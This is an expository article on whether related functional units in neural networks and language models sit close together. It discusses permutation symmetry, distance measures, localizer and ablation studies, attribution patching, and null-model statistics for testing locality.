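# Spatial organisation of functional units in neural networks: do related capabilities sit close together?

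## What it means for parts of a network to be near each other

The spatial organisation of a neural network is the arrangement of its working parts, especially whether the parts that handle related tasks lie close together. The idea comes from neuroscience. The visual cortex of humans and monkeys contains patches of neurons that respond mostly to faces, and neurons near each other on the cortical surface often respond to similar things. Researchers who study artificial networks have borrowed this vocabulary to say, for example, that a language model has a region for mathematics, or that its mathematics and computer code sit side by side. Unlike brain regions, though, most parts of a language model have no location in any useful sense, because the model is a large collection of numbers in computer memory. A claim about regions in a language model therefore has no definite meaning until someone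 defines distance.

### The parts

A neural network turns an input into an output in a series of steps called layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

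Nearly all language models are transformers, which have more kinds of parts. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the activation vector, and every layer adds to it. Some additions come from neurons and others from attention heads. An attention head scores the tokens in the text for their relevance to the current one and brings in information from them, weighted by those scores. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes each head as having three weight matrices of its own, two for the scores (query and key) and one for the information (value), plus a share of a fourth matrix that puts the result back into the activation vector. In a mixture-of-experts model, several parallel sub-networks, called experts, replace a single block of neurons, and a small router sends each token to a few of them.

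A feature is a different sort of thing, because nobody built it in. Think of the activation vector as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, start from the hypothesis that a network represents concepts as directions in this space, and that it fits in more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. To find the directions they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum:

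$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total feature activation, so that nearly all the $f_i$ are zero for any given token. Templeton and colleagues applied this to the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the sum explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. A map of an SAE's dictionary therefore shows features derived from the model, but it misses some of the model's activity and includes many inactive features.

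Neurons, heads, features and experts all count as units here, a unit being any part of a network to which someone assigns a function.

### Why the numbering of neurons carries no meaning

Software stores the neurons of a layer in a fixed order, but being next to each other in that order does not make neuron 12 and neuron 13 neighbours in the network. A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output is enough to show this.

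- Neuron 1 computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output multiplies it by 3.
- Neuron 2 computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the output multiplies it by −1.
- Neuron 3 computes ReLU(2x₂ − 1), and the output multiplies it by 2.

For the input (2, 1), the three activations are 1, 3 and 1, and the output is 3 − 3 + 2 = 2. If we store the neurons in the order 3, 1, 2 and each keeps its incoming weights, bias and output weight, the output is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2. The reordering leaves the output unchanged for every other input too, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Neurons 1 and 3, which had neuron 2 between them, are now adjacent. The weights have to move with the neurons. If the output weights stay in the order 3, −1, 2 while the neurons move, the same input gives 3 − 1 + 6 = 8.

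Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the network's function if you reorder the next layer's weights to match. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) credits this observation to Hecht-Nielsen (1990). In general form, for any permutation matrix $P$, you can replace a layer's weights $W$ and biases $b$ with $PW$ and $Pb$, and the next layer's weights $W_{\text{next}}$ with $W_{\text{next}}P^{\top}$. A network with three layers of 512 neurons has about $10^{3498}$ equivalent orderings, and Ainsworth and colleagues point out that only the random seed determines which one a training run reaches. So when a chart plots an ordinary layer's neurons by index and shows a block of related ones, the block is there by accident or because somebody sorted the neurons first.

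Larger parts can be reordered in the same way. An attention layer's output is a sum over its heads, so reordering whole heads only reorders the terms of the sum (Li and Shen, 2026, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*). Experts can also be reordered as long as the router's scores are reordered to match, according to *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025).

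The freedom to relabel units has limits, which show which groupings are real. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) works through a layer with two heads of four coordinates each. Of the 40,320 ways to relabel the eight coordinates, 39,168 mix coordinates from the two heads, and these are not symmetries of the layer. In a numerical check with random weights, exchanging a single coordinate between the heads changed the output. Which coordinates share a head is therefore a fact about the network, although the numbering of the heads is arbitrary. Experts are real partitions in a similar way. In convolutional networks, which slide a small filter across an image or a signal, order itself can matter. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) notes that shuffling the spatial positions within a filter changes what the network does, because those positions correspond to positions in the input.

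### Why the cortex is different

A biological neuron has a physical position, and the fibres that link it to other neurons take up room, material and energy in proportion to their length, so moving it changes how much of each they need. *Prefrontal connectomics* recounts that Santiago Ramón y Cajal recognised the importance of this constraint early on, and that it has since become a standard explanation for the layout of nervous systems. Levy and Calvert (2021) report that communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex. *Network architectures supporting learnability* cites the finding that the nematode worm's clusters of neurons are laid out with the lowest total connection length among 40,000,000 alternative layouts.

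*Connectivity concepts in neuronal network modeling* describes two regularities in the cortex that link wiring to function. The probability that two neurons connect falls with distance, with a length constant of 150 to 300 micrometres in local circuits. On an exponential curve with a constant of 200 micrometres, a neuron 600 micrometres away is about one-twentieth as likely to connect as one right alongside. Neurons that respond to similar stimuli are also more likely to connect. If similar neurons need to exchange signals, placing them close together reduces the length of fibre required.

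The argument has limits even for brains. *Prefrontal connectomics* reports that species from worms to humans have more long connections than strictly minimising wiring would produce. Budd and Kisvárday (2012), in *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*, instead propose a trade-off between the resources needed to build fibres and the time signals take to travel along them. In the visual cortex of the mouse, neurons with different preferences are intermixed in a "salt-and-pepper" layout. *Visual cortical areas of the mouse* discusses this layout as a puzzle for the wiring account. A neuron's position in tissue is always well defined, but does not always correspond to the neuron's function.

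Artificial networks run on physical hardware, where moving data can take far more energy than computing with it. According to one estimate in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, fetching two numbers from memory can take roughly 64,000 times the energy of adding them. But an ordinary layer uses all its weights regardless of their order in memory, so reordering them would save no energy. The usual training objective for language models also has no term for distance, only for how well the model predicts the next token. This is why Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, describe the spatial arrangement of neurons as entirely missing from today's language models.

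### Five distance measures

If the index doesn't show which parts of a network are near each other, distance has to be measured another way. A reasonable minimum requirement is that the measure stays the same when a change to the weights doesn't alter the network's function. Researchers use five main measures, which meet this requirement to different degrees.

Distance in depth is the number of layers between two units. The architecture fixes the order of the layers, so this distance is meaningful, unlike distance by index, which is arbitrary. But it is coarse, because all the neurons in a layer are at distance zero from each other. In a transformer, units many layers apart may not be very separate, because each layer adds its output to a shared activation vector, and the output of layer 3 can reach layer 30 directly.

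Another option is to call two units near when a strong connection joins them. Neurons in the same layer have no direct connection, so this measure mostly compares units at different depths. Raw weights are a poor guide to strength. With ReLU, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the layer's function, a symmetry set out in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026). The outgoing weights are ten times smaller, but the connections have the same effect because the neuron's activations are ten times larger. A usable measure has to account for both the weights and the size of the activations.

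For features the natural measure is the angle between their directions, usually given as the cosine:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Li and Shen show why the angle between directions is a better candidate for measuring nearness than the individual coordinates. After folding the learned scaling of the normalisation steps into the neighbouring weights, one can rotate a transformer's shared activation vector and adjust the weights that read from it and write to it without changing the function the network computes. The rotation changes every coordinate but preserves the angles. This holds only for the shared activation vector. Li and Shen note that inside an attention head, one can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the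 keys, subject to restrictions from the way some models encode word order. This can change the angles between queries without changing the attention scores, so angles measured inside a head mean much less.

Co-activation is the tendency of two units to be active on the same inputs. To measure it, a researcher runs the model on a body of text, records the activations and computes a correlation for each pair of units. Reordering or rescaling the units does not affect the result, and the measure can compare units in different layers or of different kinds. However, it depends on the texts as well as the model. Ainsworth and colleagues used both weights and activations to match neurons between two separately trained networks, and the two methods did about equally well when they merged the networks. This is some evidence that weights and activations lead to similar conclusions about which neurons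 do the same job, but it does not settle whether they also do so about which different neurons within one model are related.

Finally, researchers can assign positions to units. Rathi and colleagues placed the 784 units of each layer output on a 28-by-28 grid and penalised the model during training when activity did not vary smoothly across the grid. This penalty is what makes position meaningful, since swapping the places of two units after training would not change the text the model produces.

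The same units can be close by one of these measures and far apart by another. Suppose an SAE has found three features in one layer, one for the dollar sign, one for the names of American states and one for the euro sign, and their directions lie in a plane. The numbers below are invented.

| Feature | Direction | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar sign | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
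| American states | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Euro sign | (0.8, 0.6) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The dollar sign's nearest neighbour by angle is the euro sign, 37 degrees away, while the states are 90 degrees away. The states are nearest by co-activation, with a correlation of 1, while the euro sign is far off, with a correlation of −0.93. All three are at the same depth. The angle and co-activation results are both correct, because the dollar and the euro are similar in meaning, while the dollar and the states turn up in the same documents.

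### Overlap is not a distance

Many studies report that two tasks use the same units. This is a finding about overlap, the share of units that the tasks have in common, though it is easily misread as one about location. If addition and subtraction each depend on 100 neurons, and 50 of those neurons are the same, then half of each task's neurons are shared. Calculating this requires only a list of each task's neurons, with no measure of distance.

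Locality, the property that talk of regions implies, requires related units to be nearer to each other, under a stated distance measure, than they would be by chance. Overlap is the share of units that two capabilities have in common, and either property can occur without the other. Addition and subtraction might depend on exactly the same 100 neurons, scattered over every layer with no strong connections among them, so the overlap would be total but the neurons would not form a region. Or addition might use 100 neurons in layer 12 and subtraction a different 100 in the same layer, so the overlap and the distance in depth would both be zero.

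### Stating the question

A claim of locality has three blanks to fill in: related in which sense, near by which measure, and compared with what.

Two units may be related because people would assign them to the same subject, because they respond to the same inputs, or because removing either one damages the same ability. The criterion for relatedness has to be independent of the distance measure. If a researcher groups units by co-activation and also measures distance by co-activation, units in the same group will be close together by construction.

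Whether two units count as close depends on the baseline used for comparison. In a model with 32 layers of equal size, two units picked at random share a layer about 3% of the time. Suppose that units for mathematics and units for code share a layer 10% of the time. This is not evidence that the two groups are especially close if the units of every task are spread evenly over the same ten middle layers, because any two of those units would share a layer 10% of the time. The right baseline is a null model, a randomised version of the data that keeps properties such as this concentration in the middle layers and removes only the relation being tested.

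A precise version of the claim that mathematics and code form one region might be that, in layer 16, features that respond mainly to mathematical text have a higher average cosine similarity with features that respond mainly to code than with other features that are active equally often. This could be true even if the mathematics and code features activate together no more often than chance predicts.

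## Choosing the units and measuring what each one does

To test whether related units sit close together, researchers need a list of units and a description of what each one does. Both involve choices that can change the result.

### Four kinds of unit

A neuron is part of the network whether or not anyone analyses it, and a researcher can switch it off directly. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that a list of mathematics neurons may include neurons that support much of what the model does. Their method, *RACE*, ranks neurons by how consistently they contribute to a given subject. It then ranks them again on a reference set of other texts and skips any near the top of both lists.

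Researchers also use the word "neuron" for different things. Wang and colleagues mostly mean the values inside a layer's block of neurons, each with its own outgoing weights. Others mean a single coordinate of the shared activation vector, measured after a given layer. There is less reason to treat these coordinates as units, because the rotations described earlier change every one of them. They can also be counted more than once. Each layer only adds to the vector, so coordinate 7 will often hold similar values after layers 10 and 11, yet it counts as two units. A cluster of selected units in neighbouring layers could therefore partly be the same few coordinates counted several times.

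Attention heads show how information moves from one token to another, which neurons can't. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) searched the outputs of attention and of the neuron blocks for units that respond to particular rules of grammar. Agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, mainly involved the neuron blocks, while several rules that can link distant words mainly involved attention. A study of neurons alone would have missed much of how the model handles those rules. But heads are coarse units, and one head can do several jobs.

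SAE features are meant to each represent one concept. However, researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, so "the top 1% of features" can mean 10,000 features in one dictionary and 340,000 in another. An ability that relied on activity the SAE fails to reconstruct would also seem to have no features.

Experts are the easiest units to observe, since the router's choices show which experts handled each token. But an expert can handle a token without affecting the answer much. An expert also contains many neurons, so tokens from mathematics and poetry could pass through the same expert but use different neurons.

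### Selectivity

One way to assign a function to a unit is to compare its responses to two kinds of input. Neuroscientists call this a localizer. To find the language areas of a person's brain, they scan the person reading sentences and lists of non-words, and select the areas that respond more to the sentences.

The same procedure works on a model. The researcher runs both sets of inputs, records how large each unit's activation is, and computes a score for each unit, usually Welch's t-statistic:

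$$t = \frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the unit's average activation sizes on the two sets, $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ are the variances, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of inputs. A unit gets a high score if it responds more to set A and does so reliably. The researcher then sorts the units by $t$ and keeps the top fraction, such as the top 1%. This selects units even in a network where no unit is related to the ability, so the selected units need a further test.

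### The LLM Language Network study

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the language localizer to 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters, using 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words from the brain research. Each unit was one coordinate of the activation vector after a layer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per layer has 131,072 units, so its top 1% is 1,310 units.

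In 10 of the models they then ablated the selected units, which here means setting their activations to zero, and ran three benchmarks. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar, and GLUE tests broader understanding of text. As a control they ablated equally many units drawn at random from the rest of the model, with three different draws. Averaging their scores over the benchmarks and the ten models gives:

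| Share of units ablated | Score, language-selective units ablated | Score, random units ablated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.25% | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5% | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

With 1% of its language-selective units ablated, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but with random units ablated, it still produced the usual ending about the lazy dog. The effect of ablation varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Ablating 0.125% of units lowered LLaMA-2-7B's score by 21 points and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's by less than 2.

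The selected units also responded more to new sentences than to arithmetic, C++ code or random characters. This is good evidence that the units matter for language, but not that they matter only for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand its input, so it fails at any task given in words. In people, by contrast, damage confined to the language areas leaves arithmetic and reasoning largely intact.

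They then looked for counterparts of two other human brain networks in 10 models trained to follow instructions. For reasoning, they contrasted 100 hard arithmetic problems with 100 easy ones, ablated the top 1% of units and tested the models on multiple-choice mathematics questions. For social tasks, they contrasted ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. The test questions asked where a character would look for an object, sometimes after someone had moved it in the character's absence.

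The results were mixed. Ablating Phi-3.5-Mini's reasoning units lowered its mathematics score from 40.3% to 32.1%, while ablating random units gave 41.6%. In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating either the selected units or random ones changed the score by about nine points. AlKhamissi and colleagues expected the damage to grow with the difficulty of the question, and they report this pattern in three models, including Phi-3.5-Mini. But their detailed scores for Phi-3.5-Mini don't fit the pattern, showing a loss of 14 points on the easiest questions and less than 5 on the hardest. The score had less room to fall on the hardest questions, where it started only seven points above guessing.

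On false-belief questions, Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 79% to 64% after removing its social units and to 70% after removing random units. Phi-3.5-Mini fell from 51% to 18% in both cases. Qwen2.5-3B did far worse without random units (47%) than without its social units (77%). Ten stories on each side is very little data for ranking tens of thousands of units, so these failures may reflect a weak localizer as much as a lack of specialised units.

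### Confounded contrasts and matched pairs

A contrast picks out units that respond to any difference between the two sets of inputs, intended or not. Sentences and non-words differ in grammar, but also in meaning and in how familiar the words are. In the arithmetic localizer, the hard problems used numbers between 100 and 200 and the easy ones used numbers between 1 and 20, so a unit that only responds to three-digit numbers would count as a reasoning unit. Similarly, if a researcher contrasts hard mathematics questions with easy history questions, a unit that tracks the model's uncertainty will look like a mathematics unit.

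*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) makes a different objection to the language study. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and disturbing them even slightly can ruin a model. If the localizer selected these outliers, ablating them would damage language whatever their function. I think the objection is weaker about whether the localizer selects outliers than about what ablating them would do.

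Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-statistic unchanged, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor, so large activations alone don't get a unit selected. But if the selected set includes even a few units with unusually large activations for other reasons, ablating it will do more harm than ablating ordinary units. A stricter control would draw the random units from those with similarly large activations.

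Matched pairs remove many of the unintended differences. In one pair used by Hanna and colleagues, "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the cabinet" by "is". The two texts have the same topic, format and word count, so none of these can explain a difference in activation.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran the localizer on seven models, using 1,000 matched pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. They split the pairs for each phenomenon in half and selected the top 1% of units from each half. On average, the two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units. They then labelled half of the grammatical sentences "ungrammatical" at random and repeated the procedure. The overlap fell to 1%, about the level expected by chance. If the method selected outliers regardless of the contrast, the two selections should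 still have shared many units.

Another of their controls shows the limits of matching. They replaced a noun or verb with one of similar length and frequency, which made the sentence odd in meaning but kept it grammatical. The units selected with this contrast overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, compared with about 1% expected by chance, so some "agreement" units seem to respond to unexpected words in general.

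### Attribution patching

A researcher can also use a matched pair of texts to measure how much a unit's response affects the answer. The direct method is activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on one text, gives a single unit the activation it had on the other text, and records how the task score changes. This takes a separate run for every unit. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token text in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

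Attribution patching estimates all these effects together, from one run on each text and one backward pass, the calculation that yields gradients:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the unit's activation on the original text, $a'$ is its activation on the altered text, and $S$ is the task score. The gradient $\partial S/\partial a$, measured on the original text, is the rate at which the score changes as the activation increases.

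In the cabinet example, using invented numbers, the score is the model's preference for "are" over "is", which is 3.0 on the original text. One neuron has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and the gradient is 0.8. The estimated effect is (0.5 − 2.0) × 0.8 = −1.2, so patching this neuron should lower the score from 3.0 to 1.8.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays at 0.8 as the activation falls from 2.0 to 0.5. Suppose the score is actually $S = 2.2 + 0.2a^2$, where $a$ is the activation, which also gives a score of 3.0 and a gradient of 0.8 at $a = 2$. At $a = 0.5$ the score is 2.25, so the true effect is −0.75 and the estimate is 60% too large in magnitude.

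Underestimates are harder to catch, and Kramár and colleagues describe two causes. An attention score may be in a range where small changes have almost no effect, so the gradient is near zero even though a full swap would matter. A unit may also affect the output in two opposing ways, directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is +5 and the indirect effect is −4, the total is +1, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by a quarter makes the total zero. They recommend patching the highest-ranked units directly, which exposes overestimates, and then patching random groups of the remaining units to check for important ones that were ranked too low.

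The size of the error depends heavily on the model and task. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five parts with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. On one task in GPT-2, an attention head ranked 7th by direct patching but 27th by the estimate, though the estimate still recovered 95% of the 20 most important heads.

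Zhang and Wang reduce the error by adding a term for how the gradient changes. In the example above, the term is ½ × (−1.5)² × 0.4 = 0.45, which turns −1.2 into the correct −0.75. In their tests, adding the term removed 72–90% of the error for attention heads but only 2–7% for neurons measured after their nonlinear function, whose effects were already close to linear. A single ranking that mixes heads and neurons may therefore be more accurate for one type of unit than the other.

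### Direct ablation

Ablation tests a unit's effect without relying on a gradient, but the result depends on the replacement value. Zero is the simplest choice but often a poor one. If a unit's activation always lies between 9 and 11, it carries little information, yet setting it to zero gives later layers a value they never received in training, which alone may make the model fail. Replacing the activation with its mean, 10, is less disruptive. Patching in the unit's activation from another text is safer still, because the model produces that value itself.

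In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the top units and random ones depended on the ablation method. Setting the top 1% of units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units. With mean ablation, the losses were 7.9 and 5.8. This isn't a clean comparison, because they used one mean for all units instead of each unit's own, and that shared value could be unusual for many of them. The effect also varied between models, from 21 points in Gemma with zero ablation to less than 1 in DeepSeek.

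Ablation can also miss units, because removing only one of two units that do the same job may change nothing. Hanna and colleagues therefore also replace the activity of everything outside the selected parts and check whether those parts can still do the task.

Different measures of importance can give different results even within one model. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons selective for Chinese or English in 17 models.

 

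Ablating the Chinese-selective neurons hurt performance on Chinese more than on English in every model. But *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* reports that which language appears localised, and how cleanly, depends on the choice of importance measure.

### The cutoff

All these methods give each unit a score, and the researcher has to choose a cutoff, which can change whether a unit is classed as specialised or shared. Suppose a model has 100,000 units, and one of them ranks 80th for mathematics and 900th for code. If the researcher keeps the top 0.1% (100 units) for each capability, it is a specialised mathematics unit, but if they keep the top 1% (1,000 units), mathematics and code share it.

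Published cutoffs vary widely. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies attribution patching to 46 tasks, keeps the top 0.1% of neurons. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tried three larger cutoffs and measured the loss of accuracy when they set the units to zero:

| Share of units ablated | Loss, selected units (points) | Loss, random units (points) |
|---|---|---|
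| 0.5% | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 15.2 | 12.7 |

Removing the selected 0.5% of units does more than five times as much damage as removing a random 0.5%. At 5%, the difference is small, mostly because removing any 5% of units does serious damage. The 5% result alone would show little sign of specialisation in the same models.

A larger cutoff can also make specialisation look stronger. When AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated 1% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's units, the model scored 5 points lower on false-belief questions if those were social units than if they were random ones. At 2%, the difference was 26 points. In their comparison with brain recordings, a larger cutoff had the opposite effect. Small sets of language units predicted activity in human language areas better than random units did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at 0.5% and 1%.

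Using a fixed percentage also means assuming that every task needs the same number of units. Hanna and colleagues instead kept adding connections between a model's parts until the selected connections recovered at least 85% of the model's performance on a task. Subject-verb agreement needed 0.7% of the connections on average, and a task about the colours of objects needed 3%. A 1% cutoff would have included unnecessary connections for agreement and left out necessary ones for colours.

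Claims about position also depend on whether the cutoff applies to the whole network or to each layer. AlKhamissi and colleagues rank all units together, so the selected ones can fall mostly in a few layers. Wang and colleagues select the same number of neurons from every layer, which suits their aim of comparing neurons within a layer. But this method spreads the selected neurons evenly over depth, so it can't be used to tell whether an ability is concentrated in particular layers.

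## Testing whether related units are closer than chance

Once each unit has a function, a researcher can test for locality in five steps:

1. Choose a measure of relatedness that makes no use of position.
2. Choose a distance measure.
3. Compute one number that shows how well relatedness and nearness agree.
4. Compute the same number on randomised versions of the data.
5. Report how large the difference is, as well as the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong under the null model.

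### Measuring relatedness

Researchers often measure how related two SAE features are by how often they are active in the same stretch of text. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens and recorded which of about 16,000 features were active in each block. They then tried five ways of scoring how strongly each pair of features co-occurred, including the Jaccard and phi coefficients.

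The Jaccard coefficient is the number of blocks in which both features are active, divided by the number in which at least one is:

$$J = \frac{m_{11}}{m_{11} + m_{10} + m_{01}}$$

Here $m_{11}$ counts the blocks with both features active, $m_{10}$ those with only the first, and $m_{01}$ those with only the second. With $m_{00}$ for the blocks with neither, the phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

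$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

The two can disagree badly, as these invented counts for 100 blocks show:

| Pair | Blocks with each feature active | Blocks with both active | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rare features | 10 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Two common features | 80 | 64 | 0.67 | 0 |

The common features are active together exactly as often as unrelated features would be, since 80% of 80 is 64, but they have the higher Jaccard coefficient. Phi corrects for this, but features with very different frequencies can't have a high phi. If one feature is active in half of all blocks and another in 1%, their phi can't exceed 0.10, even if the rare feature is never active without the common one.

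### Measuring agreement

The next choice is a statistic that compares relatedness with distance. One option is to sort the units into groups twice, once by relatedness and once by distance, and ask how much one grouping reveals about the other. Mutual information, $I$, measures this, but it is usually above zero even for random groupings. Adjusted mutual information subtracts the average value for random groupings of the same sizes, $E[I]$:

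$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{H - E[I]}$$

$H$ is the average entropy of the two groupings, roughly the information needed to identify a unit's group. The adjusted value is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For example, if eight features are divided into two groups of four in two different ways, and three of the four features in each group stay together, the mutual information is 0.19 bits out of a possible 1. Random groupings average 0.11 bits, so the adjusted value is only 0.08.

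A simpler statistic, nearest-neighbour agreement, is the share of units whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same group. A related version needs no groups. It finds each unit's $k$ nearest neighbours by each of two measures and calculates the share that appears on both lists. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use this version to compare how two networks represent the same inputs, and prove that the expected agreement for unrelated networks is $k/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. By the same reasoning, the expected agreement by chance for 10,001 features with $k = 10$ would be 0.1%.

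The Mantel test uses all the distances instead of only the nearest neighbours. The researcher makes one table of how much each pair of units differs in function and another of how far apart they are, then computes the correlation between the tables, counting each pair once. Eight units make 28 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each unit appears in seven of them. The randomised versions therefore have to shuffle the units, moving whole rows and columns of one table together. Shuffling the 28 entries separately would usually make the p-value too small.

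Neuroscientists compute the same kind of correlation to compare a model with a brain. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) notes that the result is sensitive to whatever structure dominates both tables. It addresses this by removing the directions along which the data vary most and repeating the comparison, which shows whether a few dominant directions were responsible for the correlation.

### An example with eight features

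Suppose an SAE has four features for algebra and four for poetry, and each feature's nearest neighbour by angle is on the same topic. Three of the other seven features share any given feature's topic, so a randomly chosen neighbour would match with probability 3/7, or 43%. We would expect about 3.4 matches by chance, and we have 8.

The matches are not independent. If feature A's nearest neighbour is B, then B's is often A, so a single lucky placement counts twice. The p-value therefore can't be calculated by multiplying the chances, which would give (3/7)⁸, or about 0.001.

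A better method keeps the features in place and reassigns the topics. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight features "algebra". Suppose the two topics are perfectly separated, so that any mixed labelling would give some feature a neighbour on the other topic. Then only the real labelling and the one that swaps the two topics do this well, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, about 25 times larger than the first answer.

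The p-value also depends on how the features are arranged. If they instead form four isolated pairs, two for algebra and two for poetry, every feature's nearest neighbour is still on the same topic. But any labelling that gives both features in each pair the same topic does equally well. Six of the 70 possible labellings do this, so p is 0.086.

With thousands of units nobody can list every labelling, so researchers draw a random sample of $K$ shuffles. Gröger and colleagues give the usual formula:

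$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real data}}{K + 1}$$

The 1 counts the real labelling, which is one of the possible labellings. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Overlap needs a baseline too. Suppose two tasks each use a random fraction $q$ of a network's $N$ units. The first task uses $qN$ units, and a fraction $q$ of those also belong to the second task by luck, so the tasks share $q^2N$ units. Between them they use $2qN - q^2N$. The expected Jaccard coefficient is therefore approximately

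$$\frac{q^2N}{2qN - q^2N} = \frac{q}{2-q} \approx \frac{q}{2}$$

when $q$ is small. For the top 1% of units it is 0.5%, and for the top 0.1% it is 0.05%. If a researcher divides the number of shared units by the size of one set instead, the baseline is $q$. This matches the chance level of about 1% in Kryvosheieva and colleagues' comparison of top-1% sets.

The choice of baseline can change how a result is interpreted. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports that the top 0.1% of neurons for two tasks overlap by an average of 12.9% when the tasks are in the same domain and 3.0% when they are in different domains. The difference suggests separate systems, but random sets would overlap by only 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share about 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance.

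The formula assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be selected, but in these models the important neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. If those layers held a fifth of the neurons, each task's set would be 0.5% of their neurons and the baseline would rise to 0.25%. The 3.0% would still be 12 times the baseline, so depth alone is unlikely to explain the sharing.

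### Null models, from loose to strict

A null model is stricter if it keeps more of the properties that could produce the result without any relation between function and position.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Positions and group sizes | Function and position being completely unrelated |
| Random vectors | Labels, but none of the real geometry | The same, for features |
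| Shuffles within each layer | How each group spreads over the layers | Nearness that comes only from depth |
| Matching on firing frequency | How often the units are active | Nearness that comes only from frequency |
| Random points with the same covariance | The overall shape of the cloud of features | Apparent clusters that come only from that shape |

The first two are about equally loose. Li and colleagues used both to test whether features that are active together also point in similar directions, and their results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above chance. These results are strong evidence that the two properties are related, but they don't show how.

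Firing frequency is one possible explanation for the separation between groups. Phi is low for features with very different frequencies, so grouping features by phi tends to put those with similar frequencies together. If a feature's direction also depends on its frequency, the groups will occupy different regions even if topic has no effect on direction. There is some sign of this dependence in another SAE from the same layer, where Li and colleagues ranked the features by frequency and found that the last third lay more along the directions in which the model's activations vary most. Neither of their null models can rule out this explanation.

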